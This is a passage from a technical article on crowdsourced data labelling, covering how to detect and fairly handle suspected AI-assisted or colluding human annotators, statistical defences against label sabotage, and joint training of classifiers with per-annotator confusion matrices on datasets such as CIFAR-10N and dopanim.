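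Down-weighting is less suited to suspected AI use, where the labels may be accurate but not independent. If several flagged annotators keep making the same mistakes, the team can count their matching labels as one vote until it knows more. If the team wants human opinions, it has to leave out the suspect answers.

Withholding pay or closing an account needs stronger evidence than giving a worker's labels less weight. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch, in *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that Outlier suspended him after about three days' work for breaching its policy. He said he was waiting for $20 to $30, got no proper response when he asked about it and was "paid nothing at all". Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows how little a worker can do when a company doesn't give reasons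 or reply.

Prolific's record suggests the opposite problem, since researchers there paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified and 99.7% of the rest. They also paid in all 60 decided cases where the instructions clearly banned AI. Stricter enforcement on such a platform would deter some cheats but also lead to false accusations, which hardly anyone faces now.

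The instructions on the OpenAI projects forbid reviewers to tell annotators why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide. But annotators can't answer a charge without details. One compromise is to show the annotator the disputed items and answers without revealing what triggered the alert, and let them explain. Someone who did not make the original decision can then watch them label a fresh set of similar items. If they do as well as before, they were probably capable of the original work, though this doesn't prove that they did it unaided. If they do much worse, the reviewer should rule out nerves and unclear instructions before deciding. A lack of training can also make an honest annotator fail the same checks as a cheat. In the same union survey, 87% of data workers said that they regularly received tasks for which they had not had adequate training.

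## Limiting the harm from sabotage and collusion

A saboteur may label hundreds of items carefully to get a few false labels accepted. In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) cite groups that manipulated ratings on Amazon, Yelp and Digg. There is much less evidence of sabotage in paid labelling. Passonneau and Carpenter found no sabotage in the datasets they had collected, and researchers mostly test their defences on simulated adversaries.

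### What an adversary controls and knows

Adversaries' share of the labels can matter more than their share of the workforce. If a team collects three labels per item and doesn't limit how many items each person can label, two accounts among 1,000 can supply two of the three labels on every item. Adversaries can also do more harm by choosing which labels to corrupt. In an attack that Diochnos worked out, corrupting about 2% of all labels in this way was enough to reverse a classifier's predictions for one group.

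Researchers make different assumptions about what adversaries know. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) assumes that they can see the items and plan together, but can't see the honest annotators' answers. In the worst case that Jagabathula and colleagues consider, adversaries see every honest answer before giving their own and have unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) also lets adversaries see earlier answers, but the team collecting the answers makes its own trusted judgements last so that nobody can adapt to them.

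### Using answers that are consistently wrong

An annotator who is right 10% of the time on a two-class task has a log-odds vote weight of ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. Their votes are as informative as those of someone who is right 90% of the time, whose weight is +2.20. If abusive and acceptable messages are equally common and the first annotator labels a message "abusive", there is a 90% probability that it is acceptable.

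Reversal works less well with more classes, because a wrong answer rules out one class without showing which of the others is right. Suppose there are four equally common classes, and an annotator is wrong 90% of the time and spreads the wrong answers evenly. After each answer, the chosen class has a 10% chance of being right and the other three have a 30% chance each. An answer from an annotator who is right 90% of the time gives a single class a 90% chance. Kurve and colleagues include this kind of adversary in their multi-class model, as someone who knows the right answer and picks at random among the wrong ones.

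Reversing an adversary's answers also gives them a new way to do harm. If they realise what the team is doing, they can start answering correctly, and each correct answer will count as evidence for the wrong label. Ignoring their labels loses some information but removes their influence. If the person turns out to have misread the rating scale, reversal is safe and the team can explain the scale.

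### Lies on a few items and lies told together

A careful adversary can earn a high vote weight while mislabelling one topic. Suppose someone gets 95% of ordinary messages right but lies about every message that mentions one company, and these make up 2% of all messages. Their overall accuracy is 93%, which gives them a vote weight of 2.60. Two honest colleagues who are each right 75% of the time have a combined weight of 2.20. When both colleagues label a message about the company correctly, the adversary still outvotes them, although a plain majority vote would have produced the correct label.

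Randomly chosen gold items are a weak defence here. A set of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no message about the company, and one lie among 50 answers looks like an ordinary mistake. Kurve and colleagues also describe a "crafty" adversary who answers easy items correctly and lies only on harder ones, but their experiments cover only the simpler adversary, who lies whenever possible.

Collusion violates the assumption, made by Dawid and Skene's model and its relatives, that annotators make mistakes independently. If two annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right with probability 94% (odds of 4 × 4 to 1). If they collude and always submit the same answer, the probability is still 80%, but a model that assumes independence will calculate 94%.

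A small group can corrupt a whole dataset this way. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that if each item has at most r honest labels, all correct, and more than r colluders give the wrong answer to every item, majority voting gets every item wrong. So does the expectation-maximisation method when it starts from the majority vote, because it estimates that the colluders are always right and the honest annotators always wrong, which fits the labels perfectly. Even in a project with hundreds of honest annotators, four colluders are enough if only three honest annotators label each item.

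### Random assignment and message passing

*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) combines a method for assigning items with a method for estimating which annotators to trust. Each item goes to ℓ annotators and each annotator gets r items, with the pairings chosen at random. For a two-class task, the method codes the answers as +1 and −1 and then proceeds as follows.

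1. Give each annotator a random starting trust score, on average positive, for each item they labelled.
2. For each annotator and item, add up the other annotators' answers to that item, each multiplied by its trust score.
3. Compare the annotator's answers with these totals. The new trust score for one item comes only from the annotator's other items, so nobody's answer to an item can vouch for itself.
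4. Repeat the second and third steps, then take a weighted vote on each item.

Suppose the other annotators' totals on three items are +3, −2 and +4, and the annotator answered −1, +1 and −1. Multiplying each answer by its total and adding the results gives −3 − 2 − 4 = −9. Because the sum is negative, the method reverses the annotator's answer to a fourth item, so it automatically handles an annotator who is consistently wrong.

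The guarantee depends on a measure of the crowd's quality:

q = average of (2p − 1)²

Karger and colleagues measure the quality of a crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)² across annotators, where p is an annotator's probability of being right. Someone who is right 90% or 10% of the time contributes 0.64 to this average, and someone who guesses at random contributes zero. They prove that a constant multiple of (1/q) × log(1/ε) labels per item is enough to bring the average error below ε, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

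The proof assumes that annotators make errors independently, that each annotator is equally accurate on every item, and that annotators are right more often than wrong on average. It also requires many items and enough overlap between annotators for q²(ℓ − 1)(r − 1) to exceed 1. If q is 0.3 and each item gets three labels, each annotator has to label at least seven items. Below that threshold, repeating the steps made the results worse in simulations, and no method did better than majority voting.

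The guarantee is weak with realistic numbers of labels. If q is 0.3, with 30 labels per item and 30 items per annotator, the bound still allows an error rate of about 24%, even for a very large dataset. The formula is more useful for showing how fast errors fall as the team buys more labels.

Random, even assignment also matters in practice. On two existing datasets with uneven workloads, Jagabathula and colleagues found that the method got only 49.7% and 56.9% of the labels right, compared with 91.9% and 93.9% for majority voting. A version that adjusts for uneven workloads did about as well as majority voting. None of this protects against collusion, because colluders' errors are not independent.

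### Scoring annotators by their conflicts

Jagabathula and colleagues look for annotators whose answers conflict with other annotators' in unusual ways. They use only items that received both possible labels, since an item everyone agrees on can't help distinguish honest annotators from adversaries.

Their "soft" method gives each annotator a penalty on each item of 1 divided by the number of people who chose the same label, then averages the annotator's penalties. If four people answer "acceptable" and one answers "abusive", the four each get a penalty of 0.25 and the fifth gets 1. The method can identify careless annotators who give the same answer every time, but only if the share of honest annotators multiplied by their average accuracy exceeds one half. If honest annotators are right 90% of the time, at least 56% of the pool must be honest. A second condition becomes stricter as the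 answer these careless annotators always give becomes more common among the true labels.

Colluders can defeat the soft method by outnumbering the honest annotators on each item. The hard method therefore gives one full penalty point to a single person on each side of every conflict, choosing the people so that the points are spread as evenly as possible. A few colluders who label everything accumulate many points because they have nobody else to share them with.

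Suppose 300 honest annotators label 10 items each, so that each of 1,000 items gets three correct labels, and four colluders give the wrong answer to all 1,000.

| | Honest annotators | Colluders |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 4 |
| Items each | 10 | 1,000 |
| Soft penalty | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Hard penalty, if points spread evenly | 3 or 4 | 250 |

Removing the people with the highest soft penalties would remove honest annotators, while the hard penalties identify the colluders. For each item's final label, the team accepts the answer of whichever of the two people penalized on that item has the lower total penalty.

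Jagabathula and colleagues prove a limit on how many items adversaries can spoil when some honest annotators are always right, the rest may make mistakes, and every item has at least one correct honest label. In this example, if no honest annotator makes a mistake, four adversaries can spoil at most 32 of the 1,000 items, whatever they do. If a tenth of the honest annotators make mistakes, the limit rises to at least 152. Once there are half as many adversaries as honest annotators, the limit covers every item and so guarantees nothing. The result applies only to two-class tasks.

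The hard method can be unfair to honest people who label a lot, because it doesn't adjust for workload. In a simulation with 100 annotators, about 30 of them adversaries, the researchers removed the ten with the highest penalties. Between 73% and 94% of those removed, depending on the set-up, were adversaries or honest annotators with accuracy below 85%. The rest were honest annotators with accuracy of at least 85%, so a high penalty is a reason to check an annotator's work, not to dismiss them.

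On five real datasets, removing up to ten people raised the accuracy of six aggregation methods by 9.8% on average. That figure overstates the gain a team without an answer key could expect, because the researchers report the best result from removing between one and ten people, and such a team couldn't tell which number was best. Across all the numbers of people removed, the hard method matched or improved accuracy about 70% of the time. It removed some people who gave nearly the same answer throughout, some whose answers had no relation to the truth, and some who were accurate on only one class. The real-data results therefore show that the method finds poor annotators, but they don't test it against saboteurs.

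Some damage is unavoidable even when most annotators are honest. If five honest people label the same batch of 100 items and five colluders give the opposite answer to each, the labels don't show which five are honest, so any method that relies only on them can be wrong on 50 of the items. Assigning items individually at random is safer than giving whole batches to fixed groups, because colluders have to imitate many more people to cast doubt on the same number of items.

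### Looking for agreement that honest people would not produce

Unusually high agreement between annotators may also reveal collusion. Suppose two annotators are each right 80% of the time on a two-class task, judging by their agreement with everyone else. They would agree with each other on 68% of items if their mistakes were independent, so agreement on 95% means that their mistakes are not independent.

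Traganitis and Giannakis extend this idea to full confusion matrices. With K classes, each honest annotator's rates of agreement with the other annotators must be a combination of at most K² basic patterns (four for two classes, nine for three).

1. Calculate how often each pair of annotators agrees on the items they both labelled.
2. Estimate the rates for pairs with no items in common, and separate isolated irregularities from the overall structure.
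3. Try to express each annotator's agreement rates as a combination of other annotators' rates, and sort the annotators into two groups accordingly.
4. Treat the larger group as honest, or the group that contains an annotator the team trusts.
5. Combine the suspects' labels into a single vote per item, then aggregate that vote with the honest group's labels.

The last step preserves some of the information in the suspects' labels but stops them from counting many times over.

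The method assumes that more than K² honest annotators have sufficiently different patterns of error, that they do better than guessing and make errors independently, and that adversaries can't see their answers. Traganitis and Giannakis don't prove how often it will succeed. By contrast, *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) proves that an algorithm can estimate workers' error rates even when almost half of them behave arbitrarily and collude perfectly. This result requires the remaining workers to follow the simpler model, in which each person has a single accuracy and errors are independent.

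In tests on six real datasets with simulated adversaries added, the method of Traganitis and Giannakis beat the alternatives in most cases. With one trusted annotator, it often worked even when most annotators were adversaries. It was less effective against adversaries who behaved like ordinary annotators on most items. In a synthetic dataset where 30% of annotators were adversaries of this kind, the method detected none of them when they corrupted only a small share of the items, because it put all the annotators in the same group. An adversary with one narrow target is therefore likely to go undetected.

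Honest annotators who share a misunderstanding also agree too often, and the agreement rates alone don't distinguish that from collusion.

### Why a dishonest majority needs outside evidence

Suppose six of ten annotators agree to reverse every answer on a two-class task, while the other four answer correctly. The labels look exactly as they would if the six were honest, the four were reversing their answers, and every true label were the opposite. Karger and colleagues point out that, in general, swapping all the true labels and replacing each annotator's accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the probability of every possible set of answers unchanged. More labels or a better algorithm can't help, because both explanations predict the same data.

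Adversaries can hide without reversing every rating. Steinhardt and colleagues describe a group that behaves exactly as honest raters would if the list of items were shuffled. Its members agree with each other as often as honest raters do and make the same kinds of mistakes, but they favour the wrong items. If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, there can be at least as many impostors as reliable raters, and the team needs its own judgements to tell the two groups apart.

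If all the annotators collude, they may agree perfectly, and a program that estimates accuracy from agreement will then give them the highest accuracy score. In *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, Dong, Li and Wang (2021) propose occasionally paying for an expensive trusted check, and train a program to decide when one is worth the cost. They treat a sudden change in estimated accuracy as a possible sign of collusion. Their system also adjusts workers' pay to discourage collusion. This could work on people who collude for money, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that pay would have little effect on saboteurs.

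A few trusted judgements can be enough to decide between two groups that give opposite answers. If the trusted person is right 95% of the time, one judgement favours the group it agrees with by 19 to 1. Three independent judgements that agree with the same group favour it by 6,859 to 1.

Steinhardt and colleagues use this idea to select the best items from a large collection when most raters may be unreliable. Their method could, for example, select the best tenth of a set of crowd-written answers.

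1. Assign items to raters at random, and cap both the number of items per rater and the number of raters per item.
2. Estimate which items each rater would put in the top tenth if they had rated everything. The algorithm does this by looking for groups of raters with similar preferences.
3. After all the ratings are in, have the team rate a small random sample of items itself.
4. Find the raters whose estimated lists score best on the team's ratings, and combine those lists into the final selection.

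If 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups as large as theirs, so the team has only a few candidate groups to check. Every rater's list of top-rated items must be the same length, so a spammer can't gain influence by giving top marks to half of all items when honest raters give them to only a tenth.

The method guarantees, with 99% probability, that the average quality of the selected items is at most ε below that of the true best items, on a scale from 0 to 1. This guarantee assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and, on average, rank items much as the team does. The other raters can behave in any way, including colluding. If the number of items grows in proportion to the number of raters, neither the team nor any individual rater has to do more work.

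However, that fixed amount of work is enormous. If α is the share of reliable raters and β the share of items to select, each rater must supply a number of ratings proportional to

1 / (βα³ε⁴)

To select the top tenth with 30% reliable raters and an ε of 0.1, each rater would need to provide about 3.7 million ratings, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this requirement is probably higher than necessary, while the number of ratings required from the team itself is close to the minimum possible. The result shows that a minority of reliable raters can be enough in principle, but collecting this many ratings is impractical.

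The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the selected items. With 1,000 selected items and an ε of 0.01, ten could be completely worthless. A saboteur might therefore get a single bad item accepted even when the guarantee holds.

### Simulated attacks

Simulations can show how methods behave under conditions their guarantees don't cover, but the results depend on the kind of adversary simulated. Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, simulated a two-class task with 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 adversaries. Ordinary workers were right about 60% of the time on average, experts 85% and adversaries 15%. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool, although the results varied more from run to run as the number of adversaries grew.

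A weighted vote did worst, and fell below plain majority voting when around 30% of annotators were adversaries. It weighted each person's vote by their past rate of agreement with the consensus. That rate is never negative, so an adversary's vote always counted towards the wrong answer. The probabilistic methods could reverse the votes of people who were usually wrong.

The 35% figure probably wouldn't hold without the experts. With 35% adversaries, the average accuracy of the pool is only about 46%, so the labels alone would tend to favour the wrong answers. But the experts were known, and the system could consult them on uncertain cases, at five times the price of an ordinary worker. The adversaries in Burke and Klein also acted independently, which made them easier to identify.

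Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, tested the effects of spammers and colluders separately. They added simulated workers to four real datasets until these supplied half of all labels. The spammers answered at random, while the colluders all gave the same randomly chosen answer to each item. Dawid and Skene's model and GLAD, which also allows for the difficulty of each item, held up against the spammers but lost much of their accuracy when the colluders were added.

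Ueda and colleagues gave less weight to prolific workers by dividing each vote by the estimated probability that the worker would label that item. Someone who labels everything gets a weight of 1, and someone who labels a tenth of the items gets a weight of 10. This worked against colluders who answered every item, but it could backfire if someone spread the same false labels over many lightly used accounts. On two of the original datasets, where prolific workers were no less accurate than others, the adjustment made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy.

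The 2026 simulations on retail product names don't test collusion, because their adversaries made errors independently.

### Rules for a labelling project

A team can make sabotage harder by limiting how many items one person can label. Suppose the team wants three labels on each of 10,000 items. An attacker who wants to control two of the three labels on every item must supply 20,000 labels. That takes two accounts if there is no limit and 100 if each account can supply at most 200 labels. A limit also means recruiting and training more people, and it works only if the team can make it hard to open extra accounts. Karger and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably prevent a worker from returning under a new account.

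**Random assignment makes collusion harder.** If annotators can choose their items, colluders can pick the ones they want to corrupt. If items are assigned at random from a large pool and workloads are equal, colluders can outvote the other annotators on an item only when enough of them happen to receive it. The table shows how often that happens.

| Colluders among annotators | 3 labels per item | 5 labels per item | 9 labels per item |
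|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

Honest mistakes raise these figures, because one colluder can win a vote if an honest annotator is wrong. Extra labels help a lot when colluders are rare but very little when they approach half the pool. The team should also hide everyone's answers until the labelling is finished, so that adversaries can't adapt to them.

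**A team should concentrate its trusted checks where a false label would do most harm.** Suppose an adversary corrupts 2% of all labels, all in a group that makes up 4% of the data. The team would need to recheck 149 random items from the whole dataset for a 95% chance of finding at least one corrupted label, but five random items from the affected group would give a 97% chance. The team therefore has to consider who could benefit from a wrong classification and sample those items more heavily. The checks will also find ordinary mistakes, so the team should compare the error rate in each sensitive group with the rate elsewhere. The trusted checker should label each item before seeing the crowd's answers.

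The team should store every original label with the annotator's identity, the time and the method used to assign the item, even after combining the labels into one answer. It can then check which annotators agree suspiciously often and whether their shared errors favour the same product or person. If it later confirms sabotage, it can remove the labels from the annotators responsible, aggregate the rest again and retrain the classifier. If it has kept only the combined labels, it may have to collect the whole dataset again.

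## Training the classifier on every annotator's labels

Two-stage training reduces the labels to one answer per item, by majority vote or with Dawid and Skene's model, and then trains an ordinary classifier on those answers. A team that has kept every original label can instead use joint training, which fits the classifier and the annotators' confusion matrices together, using all of the labels.

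The difference matters most when items have few labels. Suppose 300 messages contain the same insult and each is labelled by only one of 30 annotators, so aggregation has no labels to combine. In joint training, the classifier learns that messages with this insult are usually labelled "abusive" and predicts that label for the rest. An annotator who repeatedly labels such messages "acceptable" then gets a lower estimated hit rate, so their "acceptable" labels count for less on other messages too.

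Two-stage training is quicker, works with any classifier and produces labels that people can inspect. Ibrahim and colleagues report that joint training often performs better, possibly because it uses the content of the items.

### The joint objective

For an item with features xᵢ, the classifier gives each class k a probability fₖ(xᵢ). Passing these probabilities through annotator j's confusion matrix gives the probability that this annotator chooses label l:

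Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) θⱼ(k, l)

Training then adjusts the classifier and the matrices to make the labels that people really gave as probable as possible. It minimises

loss = −Σ log( Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) )

where the outer sum covers every label collected. Annotators who didn't label an item add nothing to its loss.

Suppose the classifier gives a message a 50% probability of being abusive. Annotator A, who doesn't know the slang, catches 70% of abusive messages and never flags an innocent one. Annotator B labels 90% of messages in each class correctly. A labels this message "acceptable" and B labels it "abusive".

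| Classifier's probability of abuse | Probability of A's label | Probability of B's label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 65% | 0.65 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 1.00 = 0.55 | 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.62 | 1.09 |

With these matrices, the loss for this message is lowest at about 65%. Training pushes the classifier towards "abusive" because A often misses abuse and B seldom raises a false alarm. A classifier trained on the two raw labels would have stayed at 50%. After training, the team discards the matrices and uses the classifier alone.

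### From Raykar's method to regularised matrices

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) introduced an influential form of joint training in *Learning from Crowds*. Their classifier was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. The method alternates between the same two steps as Dawid and Skene's, but replaces the overall frequency of each class with the classifier's prediction for the item in question. The probability of class k is then proportional to

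fₖ(xᵢ) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

For the message above, this gives 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.135 for "abusive" and 0.5 × 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.05 for "acceptable", so the message is 73% likely to be abusive. The next step trains the classifier towards 73% and updates the matrices.

This figure is higher than 65% because the method multiplies the evidence from the two labels, which is correct only if the annotators make their mistakes independently. The loss in the previous section scores each label separately and, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, doesn't need that assumption, but it still fails if all the annotators miss the same slang.

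Alternating steps are awkward with a deep neural network, which takes a long time to train even once. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, found that updating the matrices after each pass through the data usually worked, but the best schedule seemed to vary between datasets. They instead proposed a crowd layer, which sits on top of the network's output and contains one matrix for each annotator. Ordinary training then adjusts the network and the matrices together, and the layer is removed afterwards. The same idea works for numerical ratings and for labelling sequences of words.

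The matrices in a crowd layer contain unconstrained weights rather than probabilities. Rodrigues and Pereira got the best results by initialising each matrix as the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that the modelled annotators initially tend to choose the class the network predicts. They warn against giving the layer more parameters than it needs, because the network's output may then stop representing the true class.

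Tanno and colleagues (2019) went back to confusion matrices made of real probabilities and added a penalty to the loss:

λ × Σⱼ Σₖ θⱼ(k, k)

The sum covers the diagonal entries, which are the annotators' probabilities of labelling each class correctly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore steers training towards explanations in which annotators are less accurate. This addresses an ambiguity, though it seems counterintuitive.

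### Why the classifier and the matrices can trade errors

Suppose messages come in two kinds, X and Y. Annotators label 80% of X messages and 20% of Y messages "abusive". All four explanations below predict exactly those shares.

| Classifier's probability of abuse for X and Y | Annotators' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 80% |
| 90% and 10% | 87.5% |
| 80% and 20% | 100% |
| 0% and 100% | 20% |

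The loss is the same for each explanation, so collecting more labels can't show which one is right. The first three explanations also lead to the same decisions. When annotators err in one direction, however, the decisions depend on the explanation, because a model that treats the annotators as perfect lets through the kinds of abuse that they often miss.

The penalty used by Tanno and colleagues favours the first explanation over the second and third. It would favour the fourth even more, which is one reason to start training from matrices with a strong diagonal. GeoCrowdNet, a later method from Ibrahim and colleagues, instead rewards the classifier for keeping its predictions for different items as far apart as possible. This also leads to the first explanation, provided training starts near it.

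Both methods therefore attribute disagreement to the annotators whenever possible. If X messages are jokes that offend 80% of competent readers, the third explanation is correct and both methods will misattribute the disagreement.

Ibrahim and colleagues give conditions under which the labels do determine the answer, given unlimited data. Each class needs some items that belong to it beyond doubt, and an annotator who labels all of that class's items correctly and never gives its label to other items. GeoCrowdNet does not need such annotators. The team still needs a few gold items to rule out swapped classes, as in the fourth explanation.

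### Modelling each doctor separately

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) tested a different kind of joint model on diabetic eye disease. Ophthalmologists had graded the 126,522 training photographs on a five-point severity scale. Two doctors gave an image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same image again later repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time.

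Their network had shared layers and a separate output for each of 30 doctors, plus a single output for all the doctors who had each graded fewer than 1,000 images. It learned to predict each doctor's grade and then averaged the predictions. In a second phase, the researchers learned a weight for each doctor without needing to know the correct grades. For each image, they combined the predictions for doctors who had not graded it and adjusted the weights until the result matched the grades from doctors who had.

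| Training method | Errors on the test images |
|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% |
| Grades corrected by an aggregation algorithm | 23.74% |
| Each doctor modelled separately, equal weights | 21.86% |
| Each doctor modelled separately, learned weights | 20.58% |
| Each doctor modelled separately, weights that vary by image | 20.63% |

Modelling the doctors separately cut the error rate by 3.25 percentage points, removing about one error in seven. Most of the gain came before the researchers learned any weights. They attribute it to the extra information in who gave which grade, because the network has to learn more from each image. Two-stage training, which corrects the grades first, gained almost nothing.

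The test is unusually trustworthy. Three retinal specialists graded all 3,547 images and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The researchers also removed from the training data the grades of anyone who had worked on the test set.

However, the method can't correct a habit that most of the doctors share. If most of them grade mild disease as healthy, their weighted average will too. Rodrigues and Pereira point out that weights only change how much a doctor's opinion counts, whereas a matrix can also correct a doctor who regularly mistakes one grade for another.

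### CIFAR-10N: errors that depend on the image

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid 747 Mechanical Turk workers to relabel its 50,000 training images, with three labels for each image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, lets researchers compare human labels with the known answers. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, as were 9% of the majority votes. For 40% of the images, at least one of the three labels was wrong.

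The researchers split the images at random into ten batches, whose error rates differed widely.

| | Individual labels wrong | Majority votes wrong | All three workers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 3 | 25.1% | 10.8% | 40.2% |
| Batch 5 | 13.3% | 7.1% | 70.0% |
| All batches | 17.7% | 9.0% | 60.3% |

Wei and colleagues conjecture that more workers maliciously submitted poor labels in batch 3, but they didn't test this. Each batch had 5,000 randomly chosen images, so harder images are unlikely to explain the poor labels, and the workers probably were different. Carelessness fits the figures better than sabotage. If errors in batch 3 had been independent, all three labels would have been right on 42% of images, and the real share was about 40%. In batch 5 the corresponding figures are 65% and 70%, because errors there were concentrated on the same hard images. A few prolific workers clicking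 through much of batch 3 could have spread errors as evenly as they were, since each worker could supply only one of an image's three labels. Voting also removed most of the extra errors, which it would not have done if workers had coordinated false answers. Workers were paid three cents for ten images, with a bonus for volume, so they could earn more by rushing than by sabotage.

Wei and colleagues also grouped the images of each class by appearance and found that the pattern of errors differed between groups far more than chance would explain. This contradicts the assumption behind a single confusion matrix, that a blurred truck and a sharp one are equally likely to be labelled "car", and it makes the errors harder to correct. The researchers trained a standard network on the human errors and on artificial errors with the same overall confusion matrix. The network was more accurate with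 the artificial errors, by 4.4 points for majority-vote labels and 9.0 points for the worst labels. Results from simulated annotators, which much of the research on joint training relies on, are therefore likely to be too optimistic.

### dopanim: a few annotators with many labels each

Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) built the *dopanim* dataset by having 20 student assistants sort 10,484 photographs into 15 kinds of animal, chosen because they form groups of similar-looking animals. Each image got about five labels, and each annotator supplied about 2,600. Individual labels were correct 67.3% of the time, and the majority vote for an image was correct 80.7% of the time.

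The researchers gave some annotators extra tutorials on particular groups of animals. They also recorded how long each label took, had annotators use sliders to rate how likely each animal was, and asked about their interest in and knowledge of wildlife. The table shows how accurate a classifier trained on all the labels was on new images.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, for comparison | 89.0% |
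| GeoCrowdNet | 84.2% |
| annot-mix | 84.2% |
| Regularised matrices of Tanno and colleagues | 81.6% |
| Majority vote | 80.3% |
| Crowd layer | 75.2% |

The researchers disclose that Annot-mix, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, comes from their own group. The best joint methods closed almost half of the gap between majority voting and correct labels. The crowd layer did worse than majority voting, and its accuracy varied by several points between runs. Too little data per annotator can't be the main reason, since each annotator supplied 12 labels for each of the 210 free parameters in a 15-class matrix. This kind of instability would occur if the unregularised layer and the network were compensating for each other's errors.

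Joint training can also save a lot of labelling. One method that estimates reliability separately for each image reached 79.3% with a single randomly chosen label per image, while majority voting needed five times as many labels to reach 80.3%. But joint training could not make up for very bad labels. When the researchers kept one label per image and chose a wrong one wherever they could, only 22% of the labels were right, and the same method reached 27.7%.

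Information about annotators was more useful for choosing them than for training the classifier. Annotators who did well on the wildlife questions, or gave consistent answers to repeated images, tended to be more accurate. But giving such information to annot-mix raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points on the full dataset, which is within the variation between runs. Weighting the votes by the slider values raised the accuracy of majority voting by 0.8 points on the full dataset and 2.2 points with two random labels per image.

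### When joint training is worth the trouble

*Trustable Co-label Learning from Multiple Noisy Annotators* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on real crowd labels, with and without a small set of correct ones. LabelMe contains 1,000 photographs of eight kinds of scene, with an average of 2.5 labels each. The bird dataset contains 5,000 images, with about five labels each for whether the bird has a perching shape. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the columns with correct labels, each classifier's training ended with 80 correctly labelled scenes or 100 correctly labelled birds.

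| Training method | Scenes | Scenes, with 80 correct labels | Birds | Birds, with 100 correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, then train | 79.4 | 84.2 | 91.4 | 91.9 |
| Dawid and Skene, then train | 82.5 | 86.3 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| Raykar's approach with a deep network | 84.8 | 86.0 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Crowd layer | 81.4 | 85.4 | 91.9 | 92.0 |

The choice of method hardly mattered on the bird dataset, where majority voting already worked well. On the scene dataset, Raykar's approach beat Dawid and Skene's model by over two points, but the advantage disappeared once each method could use 80 correct labels. Those labels raised the accuracy of majority voting by almost five points, more than switching to the crowd layer did.

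The 80 correct scene labels had a surprisingly large effect. Guan and colleagues suggest a way to estimate how many correct labels a set of noisy labels is worth, based on how much information each noisy label carries about the true class. In their experiment with handwritten digits, 60,000 labels of which only 20% were right did about as well as 1,000 correct ones. By the same formula, the 80 correct scene labels should be worth about 170 crowd labels, and the crowd had already supplied 2,500. But the formula assumes random errors. The correct labels probably helped so much because they corrected errors that annotators shared, which more crowd labels would have repeated.

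Li and colleagues' own method uses the correct labels throughout training. It adjusts the classifier's confidence to match how often the classifier is right, then multiplies the classifier's probabilities by those from the annotators' labels and divides by the class frequencies. The method reached 88.1% on the scenes and 92.6% on the birds, the best result on both.

The crowd layer's accuracy on the scenes varied by more than three points between runs. A shortage of labels per annotator may be part of the problem, because a matrix for eight classes has 56 free parameters and the average worker supplied about 43 labels. Regularisation still seems to help. Ibrahim and colleagues report accuracies on the same dataset of 82.8% for the crowd layer and 87.2% for GeoCrowdNet, which adds regularisation.

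A much larger comparison also favours joint training. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) tested 13 methods on 35 sets of real human labels in *crowd-hpo*. Training on majority votes consistently ranked worst, while GeoCrowdNet, annot-mix and a method called COINNet ranked near the top regardless of how the researchers chose the settings. But the 35 sets are seven versions each of only five datasets, and three of the seven versions deliberately keep wrong labels where possible, so the average ranks don't show how much a team with fairly good labels would gain from joint training. The tests do confirm that aggregation doesn't help when each item has only one label. On songs with a single label each, Dawid and Skene's model gave the same error rates as majority voting.

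Some methods tolerate wrong labels without using the annotators' identities. Divide-Mix, which Wei and colleagues tested, treats labels that a network fits easily as probably correct and uses the network's predictions for the other items. It reached 95.0% accuracy on the CIFAR-10N majority votes, compared with 87.8% for standard training on the same votes and 92.9% for standard training on correct labels. Divide-Mix also uses two networks and blended images, so tolerance of errors accounts for only part of the gain. It is still a strong alternative when a team doesn't know who gave which label, or when most annotators labelled only a few items.

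### Choosing settings without correct labels

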